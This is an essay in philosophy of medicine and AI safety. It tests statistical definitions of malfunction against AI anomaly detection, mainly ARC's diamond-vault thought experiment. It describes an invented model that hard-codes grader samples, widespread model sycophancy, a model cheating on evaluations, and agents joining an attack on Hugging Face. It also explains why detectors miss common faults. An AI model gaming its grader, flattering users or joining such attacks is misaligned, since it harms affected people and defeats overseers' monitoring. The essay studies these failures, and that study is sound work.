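The right standard for a neural network is less clear, because nobody writes its instructions. Developers choose the data, the structure of the network and a way of scoring its answers, and training then sets the weights. The standard could come from what the developers intended, from a written specification, from what training rewarded, or from the harm the model does to people.

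These standards give different results in the following invented case. A company trains a model to repair faulty payroll programs. In each training task, an automatic grader runs the repaired program on 20 sample employees whose correct pay is known. The model gets a reward of 1 if all 20 results are right and 0 otherwise. In one task, the program leaves out overtime. Instead of fixing this, the model adds 20 lines that recognize the sample employees and return their correct pay. It gets a reward of 1 and learns to do the same in other tasks. After release, it does this with the samples that customers supply, so every other employee who has worked overtime is underpaid.

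The developers wanted the model to remove the fault, so it malfunctions by the standard of what they intended. But intentions can be vague, and the people involved may not share them. Floridi and colleagues trace the whole issue of malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user has in mind. A customer who only wanted a program to pass a demonstration might have no complaint about this one.

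A written specification is easier to check. Suppose it requires the model to make each program give the right result for every sample without altering the samples. The model does that, so by this standard it works correctly. If the specification had also required the right pay for all other employees, the model would be malfunctioning. In practice, the developers would probably treat that omission as a mistake in the specification. According to Floridi and colleagues, when engineers discover a case they had overlooked, they fix the program, add the case to the requirements and write a new test for it. Since they correct the specification to fit what they wanted, intention seems to be the more basic standard.

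If the standard comes from training, the model works correctly. This view has a respectable parallel in biology, where natural selection preserved hearts that pumped well. Training likewise strengthened the behaviour that earned reward. Returning the listed amounts earned the full reward, so training selected the behaviour for doing that. This view also resembles the argument that a program that adds by mistake works perfectly well as a program for adding.

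Under the same account, if one of the listed amounts is wrong, a model that repaired the program properly would get no reward and so would count as malfunctioning. Boorse's complaint about selection and the past also applies. If developers used to reward long answers and now want short ones, a long-winded model is still doing what training selected it to do. And developers who discovered the false repairs would presumably change the grader and retrain the model, which would make little sense if the grader defined success. Past rewards help explain why the model behaves as it does, but they are a poor account of what it is supposed to do.

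If harm is the standard, whether the model malfunctioned depends on what the customer does next. Employees lose money if the customer runs the program, but nobody does if the customer deletes it, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. Wakefield's own harm requirement can't simply carry over to this case, because it excludes harm to others, and the people an AI system harms are nearly always others.

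Without that restriction, harm alone would count too many things as malfunctions. A correctly repaired program might deduct pay from workers who arrive late, and they would be worse off because it worked correctly. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?*, which applies the harmful dysfunction analysis to surveys of drinking, makes a similar distinction for people. Failing at work or in a marriage is a harm, but it often happens to people with no disorder.

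The statistical criterion can't be applied until somebody chooses a reference set. If the model had made false repairs in 95 of every 100 training tasks, another false repair would be normal compared with its own record but very unusual compared with repairs by competent human programmers. Boorse's theory would also need a goal. If the goal is reward, the false repair does at least as well as a typical repair. If the goal is correct pay, it does worse than the human repairs but no worse than the model's usual work. The statistics can't supply the goal, so it has to come from a standard such as the developers' intention.

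| Standard | Verdict on the false repair | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers' intention** | Malfunction | Developers who wanted only to pass the samples |
| **Written specification** | Works correctly | A requirement to pay every employee correctly |
| **What training rewarded** | Works correctly | A grader that also used employees unknown to the model |
| **Harm to those affected** | Malfunction, if the customer runs the program | A customer who never runs it |
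| **Statistical abnormality** | Normal for this model | A reference set of human repairs |

For most purposes, the developers' intention seems the best of these standards, and the specification records it in a form other people can check. But developers may intend something bad. If a company trains a model to mislead its customers and the model does so, the model works correctly by this standard. It is clearer to say that such a model works as intended and does harm than to give a single verdict.

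### When nobody can judge the output

The main practical objection to the standard view is that somebody has to be able to tell whether an output meets the standard. Proponents of anomaly detection want it for cases in which nobody can, like the vault whose owner sees only images of the diamond. A very long payroll program might be another, if no reviewer could follow it. The reviewer would know that the program ought to pay people correctly, but not whether it does. A detector could at least report that the repair, or the processing behind it, was unusual.

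This is a serious objection to relying on standards alone to find malfunctions, but it does not affect the definition. Boorse's cases of hidden disease help explain why, even for someone who rejects his statistical criterion. A person whose immune system is destroying the cells that make insulin has a disease for years before the usual signs appear. Similarly, a payroll program that leaves out overtime is faulty even if nobody ever notices.

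A detector does not remove the need for judgement either, because somebody chose its reference set. Floridi and colleagues say we should compare a dart gun with similar guns, but they warn against comparing a broken gun with other broken guns and concluding that it works. To follow this advice, we must already know which guns are broken. Christiano's method needs a similar check on its training cases. If the reference set for the payroll model consists of 1,000 false repairs, the detector will pass the next false repair and may well flag the first genuine one. To avoid this, the developers have to find repairs that really removed the fault, which they can't recognize without a standard.

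Even if this reply is right, a detector would be useful if it reliably extended people's judgement from easy cases to hard ones, which is the task Johnston and colleagues set theirs. Some detectors instead compare each case with ordinary traffic that nobody has checked case by case. Operators who treat these detectors' flags as signs of trouble are still judging that most of the traffic is acceptable. If they are wrong, the detector will miss faults that are common in the traffic, and collecting more of the same traffic will not correct the error.

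## Good behaviour that is rare

Half of the definition claim is that anything sufficiently unusual is malfunctioning. Boorse rejected this with the example of red hair, which is unusual but healthy. (His other example, type O blood, is a poor choice because it is one of the most common blood groups.) A defender of the claim can always reply that hair colour was the wrong thing to measure. Less trivial cases show the problems with that reply.

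### Harmless and useful rarities in medicine

About one person in 10,000 has situs inversus totalis, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen mirror the usual arrangement. Paschala and Koufakis (2015), in *Looking in the mirror*, describe a man of 50 who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain. X-rays showed his heart and stomach on the right side of his body. His pain came from a urinary tract infection and had nothing to do with his unusual anatomy.

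Most people with situs inversus have no symptoms, because their organs work as they should. But Paschala and Koufakis estimate that 25% of them also have primary ciliary dyskinesia, a disease in which the tiny hairs that should clear mucus from the airways don't work properly, leading to repeated infections and lung damage. *Situs Inversus Totalis in the Neonatal Setting* reports that half of all people with the disease have situs inversus. Together, these figures imply that about one person in 20,000 has the disease, so finding mirror-image organs raises its probability from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4. This strongly supports the claim that abnormality is evidence of malfunction, yet three out of four people with this abnormality don't have the disease.

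We could not save the definition claim by ignoring where people's organs are and comparing only how well the organs pump blood and digest food. The man in the emergency department was probably ordinary on those features, but we would choose them because we know what hearts and stomachs are for. The judgement that he was healthy would then rest on function rather than rarity.

Boorse's theory counts only shortfalls of function as diseases, so it excludes red hair, a long-distance runner's heart and most mirror-image organs. This makes it fit medical usage slightly less well, because the American Medical Association's list of diseases included some purely structural oddities, such as a missing earlobe. Boorse suggests that some of these conditions have varieties that impair function, and that others may be listed only for convenience in record-keeping. He leaves the rest as anomalies in his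 theory.

Exceptional ability can be a harder case for him than the runner's heart suggests. Eero Mäntyranta, a Finnish cross-country skier, won seven Olympic medals and had an extremely high proportion of red cells in his blood. *Erythropoietin* recounts that people suspected Mäntyranta of doping until the geneticist Albert de la Chapelle found that he and his family had inherited an unusually sensitive receptor for erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red cell production. *Truncated erythropoietin receptor causes dominantly inherited benign human erythrocytosis* (1993) traces the condition to one changed letter in a gene, which cuts the last 70 amino acids off the receptor. According to *Genetic Background of Congenital Erythrocytosis*, the missing piece includes the docking site for a protein that ends the hormone's signal.

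Mäntyranta's blood could carry more oxygen than other people's, but his receptor was worse at ending the signal. Boorse says that an overactive thyroid functions poorly because it secretes more hormone than the body needs, and the same reasoning might imply that Mäntyranta, an Olympic champion, had a disease. Boorse could accept this, because he doesn't think diseases have to be undesirable. But then calling a condition a disease no longer implies that it is bad for the person who has it.

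The protein PCSK9, which slows the removal of LDL cholesterol from the blood, raises the same difficulty, because people can be healthier when it does less than usual. *Hypocholesterolemia in liver and cardiovascular disease* estimates that 1% to 3% of adults have a gene variant that weakens or disables it. In one study, African American participants with such variants had 28% less LDL cholesterol on average and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease over 15 years. Boorse could reply, as he did about the triglyceride gene, that a part which no longer helps has no function left to lose, though physiologists would have to establish that for PCSK9. Fagerberg (2024), in *A Domino Theory of Disease*, instead accepts that some plausible dysfunctions are clearly not pathological, and counts only a narrower group, which she calls domino dysfunctions, as disease.

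These disputes concern a few awkward cases, and Boorse's theory handles most harmless rarities well. A detector that measures only distance from the average has no comparable way to distinguish harmless rarities from malfunctions.

### A clever defence of the diamond

In ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano raises the same problem for his own proposal, describing it as anomaly detection that works "too well". He believes his method can probably tell tampering with the sensors from a clever defence that stops a thief from taking the diamond, but it may also be able to tell a successful defence from an uneventful day. If nobody attempted a robbery in the training cases, a defence is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the detector may flag it as readily as tampering.

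The procedure with ε shows how this happens. In the earlier example, successful defences made up 4.9% of the training cases and passed the test. Suppose thefts are rarer, with no attempt in 99.4% of the cases, a successful defence in 0.5%, and sensor tampering in 0.1%. The table gives the results for the original ε of 0.01 and a smaller one.

| Set of reasons | Share of training cases | Plausibly good if ε = 0.01? | Plausibly good if ε = 0.002? |
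|---|---|---|---|
| **No theft, theft stopped, tampering** | 1.000 | Yes | Yes |
| **No theft, theft stopped** | 0.999 | Yes | Yes |
| **No theft, tampering** | 0.995 | Yes | No |
| **No theft** | 0.994 | Yes | No |
| **Theft stopped, tampering** | 0.006 | No | No |

With an ε of 0.01, "no theft" alone is enough to explain 99% of the training cases. This explanation does not cover successful defences, so the procedure flags every defence along with every case of tampering. The defences differ from those in the earlier example only in how often they occur.

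With an ε of 0.002, the procedure flags only tampering, because 0.002 lies above the share of tampering and below the share of successful defences. To choose such a value, the developers would have to know roughly where the gap between the two shares is, without knowing which cases are tampering and which are defences. No value works for a defence that never occurred in training, because its share is zero and ε has to be larger than zero if there is any tampering.

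If the same proportions held after training, five out of six flagged plans would protect the diamond and one would only make it look protected. An owner might still be right to reject every flagged plan if being deceived is more than five times as bad for her as losing a defence that works. That depends on what she could do instead, which a detector doesn't measure.

Christiano thinks the method would still be worth having, partly because an AI could be very capable without using new mechanisms everywhere. Its plans could be too complicated for any human to understand, as long as the diamond's image still reached the camera in the normal way. This seems right for a plan that, for example, schedules the guards better than any person could. The argument is less reassuring when the AI protects the diamond in a new way, which is what an owner facing a new kind of thief would most want.

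### Proofs that almost no attempt produces

In some tasks, the desired outcome is an outlier. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, presents a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and significance. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours.

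Epoch AI first ran five models, each with one attempt per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one by finding a counterexample, and the other models solved none. The success rate was about 0.6% over 340 attempts. If the reference set is these attempts and the feature is whether an attempt ended in a valid proof, the two successes are anomalies and the 338 failures are normal.

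Nobody would call the two proofs malfunctions, because a separate program checks them. It compares each submission with a trusted copy of the problem and accepts it only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. The number of other attempts that reached the same result doesn't affect the check.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Solutions to these problems became much less unusual within about three months, but this had no bearing on whether the first two proofs were correct.

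A well-known earlier case is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, and Lee Sedol in 2016. The program put the chance that a human would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000, but played it because its search indicated that it was good, and won the game. AlphaGo estimated how usual a move was separately from how likely it was to lead to a win, and it needed the win estimate to identify unusual moves worth playing.

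### Scoring only harmful departures

One way to avoid flagging rare good behaviour as malfunction is to follow Boorse and flag only departures in a harmful direction. This is easy for a feature such as the share of tasks an agent completes. But the reference set can't be used to determine which direction is harmful, because on Hausman's account, which level of functioning is more efficient doesn't depend on how common it is.

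Finding a direction for a network's activations is much harder. A model such as Mistral 7B has thousands of activations at each layer, and few have a known connection with good or bad performance. Someone could train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use the direction that separates them, much as Johnston and colleagues did with their probe for misconceptions. But a detector trained on labelled faults may miss faults of other kinds, which are the ones an anomaly detector is meant to catch.

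Testing only for abnormality in a sensible direction still produces false alarms. A high proportion of red cells is the right thing to look for if the concern is doping, and a test that ignored low values would still have flagged Mäntyranta. His low level of erythropoietin was evidence against doping, but according to *Erythropoietin* it did not fully settle the matter, because doctors can lower the level before a test. He was cleared by an explanation of why his proportion of red cells was high.

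### Two sensors and their shared cause

Christiano's remedy also relies on explanation. He thinks the problem can't be fixed with only a camera, because "the normal reason for the image" could refer to any stage in the chain of causes behind it. One stage is that nobody tried to steal the diamond, and a later one is that the diamond is safe. The owner cares about the later stage, but nothing makes the detector pick out that stage over the others.

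He therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody attempts a theft, or when a defence stops a thief, the camera image and the plate reading both look right because the diamond is safe. When a robber tampers with the camera and the plate, both readings still look right, but the diamond's safety is not the cause. The idea is to trace both readings back to their nearest common cause, which should be the diamond's safety. That cause explains the readings on uneventful days and after successful defences, but not after tampering.

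The procedure changes as follows:

1. Find the mechanisms that explain why the camera and the plate so often look right together in training.
2. Consider every selection of these mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of that joint result.
3. For a new case, keep only the selections that also explain the camera image by itself and the plate reading by itself.
4. Among those, find the selection that explains the least of the agreement between the two readings, and flag the case if it leaves the agreement unexplained.

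The third step is new. In the earlier version, the detector could flag a successful defence by using a selection that left out defences because they were rare. Now the selection must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because without the defence it could not explain why the camera shows a diamond. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement in training. With both links, the selection explains the agreement, so the detector does not flag the defence.

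When a robber tampers with the sensors, the selection has to include the effects of tampering on the camera and on the plate. But it can leave out the fact that the two readings agree because one robber decided to tamper with both, since that connection accounts for almost none of the agreement in training. The selection then explains each reading separately and leaves their agreement as a coincidence, so the procedure flags the case.

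Christiano illustrates this with covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The covariance version needs some training cases in which the diamond is missing from both readings. If both readings showed the diamond every time, their covariance would be zero and there would be no covariation to explain. The owner could supply such cases by occasionally removing the diamond herself.

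A robber who leaves a glass copy of the same weight raises a more serious doubt. The camera and the plate respond to a single object, just as they do on an ordinary day. If their nearest shared cause is "an object with this appearance and weight is on the plate", the copy passes. Christiano would presumably suggest adding more sensors, since he says the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than two readings. A device that tested hardness would expose the glass. But whoever chooses that device has to know how diamonds differ from glass and that the owner cares about the difference.

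The remedy has not been worked out in detail. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had mostly put it aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work, though he considered the remedy plausible for simple explanations. If it works, it will do so by finding the cause the owner cares about. It would then not flag a successful defence even if one had never happened before, so rarity would no longer make a case suspicious.

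### Reviewing unusual cases instead of blocking them

The simplest way to avoid punishing good behaviour for being rare is to treat a flag as a request for review. Christiano says this may be enough when the aim is to catch a model that has started to betray its developers. The developers could shut the system down, examine the case and retrain the model on it. He adds that it may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case. Review also takes time, which limits how many flags people can examine.

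The Erdős problems are close to ideal for review, since a program can check a proof that no human has read. But a reviewer who accepted only proofs written in Lean would reject some good work. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. Translating the result into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

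Mäntyranta's case shows how long a review can take when no ready-made test exists. The paper describing his family's mutation appeared in 1993, long after he had stopped racing.

There seem to be few direct measurements of what is lost when operators suppress unusual but correct outputs. In further experiments that give some idea of the loss, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and the model solved five of them at least once. The table compares these results with the common rule of accepting a result only if more than half of the attempts reach it.

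| Problem | Successful attempts | Accepted by majority rule? |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 of 4 | No |
| **74** | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| **126** | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| **548** | 1 of 3 | No |
| **571** | 1 of 3 | No |

The majority rule would discard three of the five solutions. The attempts were few and not uniform, so the proportion could easily differ elsewhere, and nobody with a proof checker would use the rule on these problems. Where there is no checker, agreement among attempts is a tempting substitute. It tends to keep correct answers to problems the model already solves reliably and to reject those to hard problems, where a single success may be the most valuable thing the model produces.

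Filtering answers by agreement among different models can also discard correct ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports on an earlier set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs and four of them in both, including one that no other model had solved. A filter that compared its answer to that problem with other models' answers would have discarded it as an outlier, although a filter that used GPT-5 Pro's own attempts would have kept it.

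Medicine offers a better-documented example of the benefits of studying rare cases that turn out well. *The PCSK9 revolution and the potential of PCSK9-based therapies to reduce LDL-cholesterol* describes two women and a man who produced no PCSK9. Their LDL cholesterol was seven to eight times lower than normal, with no apparent ill effects from the low level, and one of the women seemed to be in good health. Together with the lower rate of heart disease among people with weaker variants, these cases gave researchers strong reasons to develop drugs that block PCSK9 in other people. A reviewer who could only choose between "fault" and "false alarm" would have classified all three cases as false alarms.

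## Bad behaviour that is common

The other half of the definition claim is that nothing can malfunction unless it is abnormal. If some faults affect most of a group, abnormality is not necessary for malfunction. Such faults also matter to anyone who accepts only the evidence claim, because a detector that treats common behaviour as normal will miss them, however accurately it measures frequency.

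Philosophers of medicine have argued since the 1970s about widespread conditions such as tooth decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names these conditions as one of the two issues that responses to Boorse have focused on.

### Diseases that nearly everyone has

Boorse raised this problem himself in 1977. He listed tooth decay, hardened arteries, irritated lungs and the enlarged prostates of old men as diseases typical of the whole population or of one sex or age group. He accepted that doctors are prepared to regard everyone in a reference class as functioning abnormally. But it seems impossible for everyone in the class to function abnormally if disease is function below the typical level.

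Neander gave the objection its best-known form in 1991. Suppose an epidemic damages most people's lungs. The typical efficiency of lungs falls, so the damaged ones are no longer below it. If most lungs stop supplying oxygen, doing so is no longer their typical contribution to survival, so on Boorse's theory it is no longer their function and no lung is failing at it. Neander wrote that on this view, if enough of us fall ill, "we cease to be diseased, which is nonsense". Garson quotes her in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* and adds a real example, the poisoning of frogs by ultraviolet radiation. Critics still use the objection. *Rethinking Functions*, which defends the view that functions are contributions to goals, responds to a version in which pneumonia has disabled most of a population's lungs.

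Boorse's earliest reply was that many of these conditions are less typical than they look. His definition requires a body part to work everywhere it normally works. Suppose everybody has two decayed teeth out of 28, and decay affects every position equally often. Any particular tooth is then sound in about 93% of people, so each decayed tooth is unusual for its position even though nobody has a healthy set. This reply covers tooth decay and fatty patches that form at different points in different people's arteries, but not conditions that affect the same place in everyone, as when polluted air irritates all lungs evenly. Because of such cases, Boorse conceded that the explanation was inadequate, "if not sophistical".

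Boorse therefore added the clause about environmental agents. It covers the irritated lungs but, as he recognised, not a universal genetic disease. It also doesn't cover decline that comes from within the body. His reference classes are age groups, so a decline that all 85-year-olds share is normal for that age, although some medical authors list such declines as diseases. In 1997 he offered to drop the clause, and by 2014 he had done so, remarking that it might not be worth the criticism it had attracted.

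According to Garson, Boorse gave another reply in 2002, that what is typical of a species depends on its history as well as its present. The relevant period must be longer than "a lifetime or two" and might include millennia, so a sudden epidemic barely changes what is typical. Suppose that a disease has disabled 90% of lungs for the last 20 years of a 1,000-year period in which the population stayed constant. The disabled lungs make up only 1.8% of the total over that period, so they still count as diseased.

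Defining function by typical contributions over millennia seems a good answer to Neander's epidemic objection. Garson objects that it undermines one of Boorse's main arguments for his theory, that biologists and ordinary people recognize functions without referring to history. Boorse wanted the organs of lions that came into existence by accident to have functions, but lions with no past have no typical contributions over millennia. This weakens his case against theories based on natural selection, but it doesn't make his reply wrong about epidemics.

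A disease that has been nearly universal for the whole period is a harder case, because it would count as normal under Boorse's theory unless it varied from place to place in the body. Some philosophers avoid this result by giving up statistical normality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a proposal by Wachbroit, who compares the normal organ in a physiology textbook to the ideal entities of physics. The textbook organ is a simplified description that helps explain how real organs work, and perhaps no real organ matches it, so an entire population could fall short of it.

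### Diseases that many people have

Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, knows of no truly universal disease, but he argues that common diseases are enough to create a problem for statistical definitions of dysfunction. He describes a 70-year-old man whose heart pumps out 20% of its blood with each beat, compared with an average of 60%. Fluid is leaking into his lungs and he is short of breath. If 1% of men his age have hearts this weak, he has a disease by any reasonable statistical cut-off. If 20% did, he would be just as breathless, but a cut-off near the bottom 2% would classify his heart as normal.

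Schwartz cites studies in which an enlarged prostate caused serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70, Alzheimer's-type senility affected 16% of people over 85, and a hip disorder affected more than 30% of the dogs in some breeds. None of these conditions has a clear environmental cause, so Boorse's clause would not have covered them.

Hausman's reading of the theory, which measures everyone against the median, covers common diseases as long as they affect fewer than half of the group. Beyond that point, the median member has the disease too, and the theory can only count it as one by appealing to history.

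Schwartz prefers to take the consequences of poor functioning into account. He imagines two areas of the brain, A1 and A2, that lose cells as people age. Among men of 70, the 30% with the weakest A1 have symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but only the 2% with the weakest A2 do. Doctors would call the weakest 30% of A1s dysfunctional, but only the weakest 2% of A2s. The cell counts could have the same distribution in both areas, so the distributions can't justify the different cut-offs.

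Schwartz counts a consequence as bad only if it is a significant loss of some activity that has long been standard in the species, such as walking or seeing. A person's dislike of it is not enough. So frequency still has a role, but how usual walking has been over a very long time matters much more than the number of dogs with bad hips today.

Garson argues that any account of malfunction based on what people want will need statistics in a similar way. He would like retractable claws, but his hands are not defective without them, because he cannot reasonably expect them. He thinks only the way hands usually work could justify that expectation. He may be right about hands, but expectations about machines can have other grounds. Schwartz imagines a printer model whose units print between 8 and 12 pages a minute. What counts as normal for that model depends on the manufacturer's specifications,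 advertised promises and what buyers generally understand. Every unit could fall short of those standards, as every gas range did.

### The same problem in a detector

A plain anomaly detector does not assign functions, so it can't get the function of lungs wrong. But it calculates its average and its measure of normal variation from the reference set, and a common fault changes both.

Suppose a detector compares hearts by the share of blood they push out with each beat. Healthy hearts average 60% and failing hearts 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each group. The detector flags any heart whose squared Mahalanobis distance from the average of the whole reference set is greater than 4, meaning it is more than two standard deviations away.

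| Share of hearts that are failing | Average of the reference set | Squared distance of a typical failing heart | Squared distance of a typical healthy heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 59.6 | 38.4 | 0.0 |
| **20%** | 52.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| **50%** | 40.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **95%** | 22.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

When 20% of the hearts are failing, the detector already fails to flag a typical failing heart. The average has fallen by only 8 points from 60, but the variance is now more than ten times that of healthy hearts alone, so a gap of 32 points is no longer extreme. A detector that used the median, as Hausman does, would keep flagging typical failing hearts until a larger share of the population was failing. When 95% are failing, the detector flags the healthy hearts. Boorse's theory, applied to the same population without its history, would not flag them because it never counts superior function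 as disease, but it would also call the failing hearts healthy.

### Faults in the reference data

When developers build the reference set from a model's own behaviour without checking it, they include the model's faults. Classifiers get some familiar pictures wrong, and a model that has learned to game its grader may do so in most of its training tasks.

The epsilon procedure in ARC's 2022 post allows for bad cases as long as their total share is below ε. Suppose the developers of the diamond-guarding system have underestimated that share. In 90% of their training cases nobody attempted a theft, in 5% a defence stopped the thief, and in the remaining 5% someone tampered with the sensors.

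| Set of reasons | Share of training cases | Plausibly good if ε = 0.01? | Plausibly good if ε = 0.06? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No theft, theft stopped, tampering** | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| **No theft, theft stopped** | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| **No theft, tampering** | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| **No theft** | 0.90 | No | No |
| **Theft stopped, tampering** | 0.10 | No | No |

With an ε of 0.01, only the complete set of reasons explains at least 99% of the cases. It is therefore the only plausibly good set, and it includes tampering, so the procedure passes all tampering as well as every honest case. The detector would never raise a false alarm, and the developers might take this as a sign that it was working well.

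Raising ε to 0.06 would make the procedure flag tampering, but also every successful defence. No value of ε can separate two reasons that are equally common. If tampering were more common than defences, any ε large enough to flag tampering would also flag defences. If a single bad reason accounted for more than half of the cases, ε would have to be larger than 0.5 to flag it. Every good reason would then have a share smaller than ε, so the procedure would flag everything.

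### A habit that many models share

Developers could try to avoid this problem by comparing their model with other companies' models. That would expose a fault peculiar to one model, but probably not sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. A model that flatters its users as much as the other ten do is abnormal only when compared with people.

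Human answers are an imperfect reference set because a model can differ from people by being more patient or better informed, and a detector would flag those differences too. Another paper by Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT* (2025), measured sycophancy without relying on what is usual. The experimenters described moral conflicts to models from each party's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both the party at fault and the wronged party that they were not in the wrong. At least one answer in each such pair must be mistaken, even if every model and every person gave the same two answers.

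The 2025 experiments on dependence also suggest how sycophancy could spread. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train on such ratings will tend to make sycophancy more common. A detector that uses current models as its reference set will then be less likely to flag it.

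### When most of a group joins in

Bad behaviour can become common much faster in a group of agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

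An agent that took part in the attack was therefore typical of its peers. If a detector had compared the agents on a single feature, scored 1 for taking part and 0 for not, the average would have been about 0.58. The squared Mahalanobis distance would have been 0.7 for an agent that took part and 1.4 for one that did not. Neither distance would normally lead to a flag, but the agents that stayed out of the attack would have had the higher anomaly score.

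*What is it to be healthy?* uses heavy drinkers to make a similar point against Boorse. A heavy drinker's liver may work badly, but it is normal compared with other heavy drinkers' livers. Being healthy therefore means being normal for an appropriate reference class, and Boorse has to explain which classes are appropriate. Agents from earlier evaluations would presumably have been a better comparison for the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But people could judge the attack wrong without that comparison, and it would have been just as wrong if all 1,200 agents had taken part.

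### Cheating that changes the score

Common bad behaviour can also distort tests of a model's capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating, and that it did not consider its figures robust. The scoring rule would probably have made little difference if the model had cheated only very rarely, so cheating was probably not statistically abnormal in the attempts that decided the result.

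In a hypothetical test, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that would take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly 40 times, passes by cheating 30 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating. Eight hours is beyond the model's 50% time horizon only if cheating counts as failure. Evaluators cannot choose between these rules just by counting the cheating accurately, because the choice depends on what they want the test to measure.

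### A cleaner or earlier reference set

Supporters of anomaly detection can reply that each of these examples uses a bad reference set, and that the fault would show up against a cleaner or earlier one. This reply has considerable merit. The agents' conduct would probably have looked very strange when compared with data from before the Hugging Face attack, just as damaged lungs look strange when compared with data from before an epidemic. Using older data in this way is similar to Boorse's appeal to the history of the species.

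However, an earlier reference set shows only that something has changed. If a company trains its assistant to stop flattering people, a detector built on last year's conversations may flag the improvement. There may also be no suitable earlier period for sycophancy, since Mallen and colleagues had already noted it in 2023.

Removing cases of bad behaviour from the training set can make the epsilon procedure work again. Suppose the diamond's owner has 1,000 training cases in the same proportions as the last example, so 50 involve tampering. She has an inspector look inside the vault after each case, and she removes the cases in which the diamond is gone. If the inspector detects 49 of the 50 thefts, 951 cases remain, and only one of them, or about 0.1%, involves tampering. With an ε of 0.01, the procedure flags tampering and passes successful defences, which now make up about 5% of the cases.

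The inspector distinguished tampering from successful defences by checking whether the diamond was there. Counting alone would have given the owner no reason to remove one group and keep the other, because the training set contained equal numbers of each.

Doctors face the same difficulty. Medical writers often say that their normal values describe the average healthy person rather than the average person. Boorse calls this unfortunate for anyone who wants to define health statistically. Somebody must decide who is healthy before calculating the average. Some limits may not come from averages. Boorse mentions a textbook that gives 95 as the highest normal diastolic blood pressure, and suggests that the limit may reflect higher rates of illness and death outside the normal range.

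To remove sycophancy from a reference set, someone would have to read the conversations and delete the flattering answers. Reviewers who shared the preferences of the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would leave many of those answers in.

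## Choosing the comparison group, the features and the cut-off

A defender of the definition claim can answer almost any counterexample by proposing a cleaner reference set, better features or another cut-off. These answers are convincing only if we can justify the choice without relying on our opinion of the case. Abnormality would then be a fact about the system that could support a verdict of malfunction. If we have to know the verdict before we can choose, the statistics can't justify it.

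### Why sex and age?

Boorse divides each species into reference classes by sex and age. In 1977 he also used race, but his later definition leaves it out. In *What is it to be healthy?*, the philosopher Elselijn Kingma asks what makes these the right reference classes.

Other divisions would ruin the theory, as the comparison of heavy drinkers with one another showed. Short-sightedness would be normal in a class of short-sighted people. Boorse can't exclude that class by saying that short-sightedness is a defect and sex is not, because his theory is meant to determine which conditions are defects. He needs some biological fact that justifies dividing people by sex and age but not by short-sightedness.

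Boorse describes a proper reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma examines each part of this phrase for a fact that determines which classes are proper. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees do not. If it means a natural kind, people with Down's syndrome seem to form one as much as men do, since in both cases a genetic structure causes recognizable outward features. Uniformity doesn't help either, because people with the same genetic syndrome are often strikingly alike, which is how doctors recognize it. "Design" might mean what is innate, but Huntington's disease is innate, while age and, in some animals, sex are acquired. It might also mean what natural selection maintains, but selection maintains sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to health.

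Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in also dividing people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though Boorse denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, it is normal among homosexual people. The two theories agree on the facts about everyone's body and behaviour, so Kingma thinks those facts cannot decide between them. She concludes that the choice is a value judgement, and that Boorse's theory presupposes its answer about homosexuality.

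### Replies to Kingma

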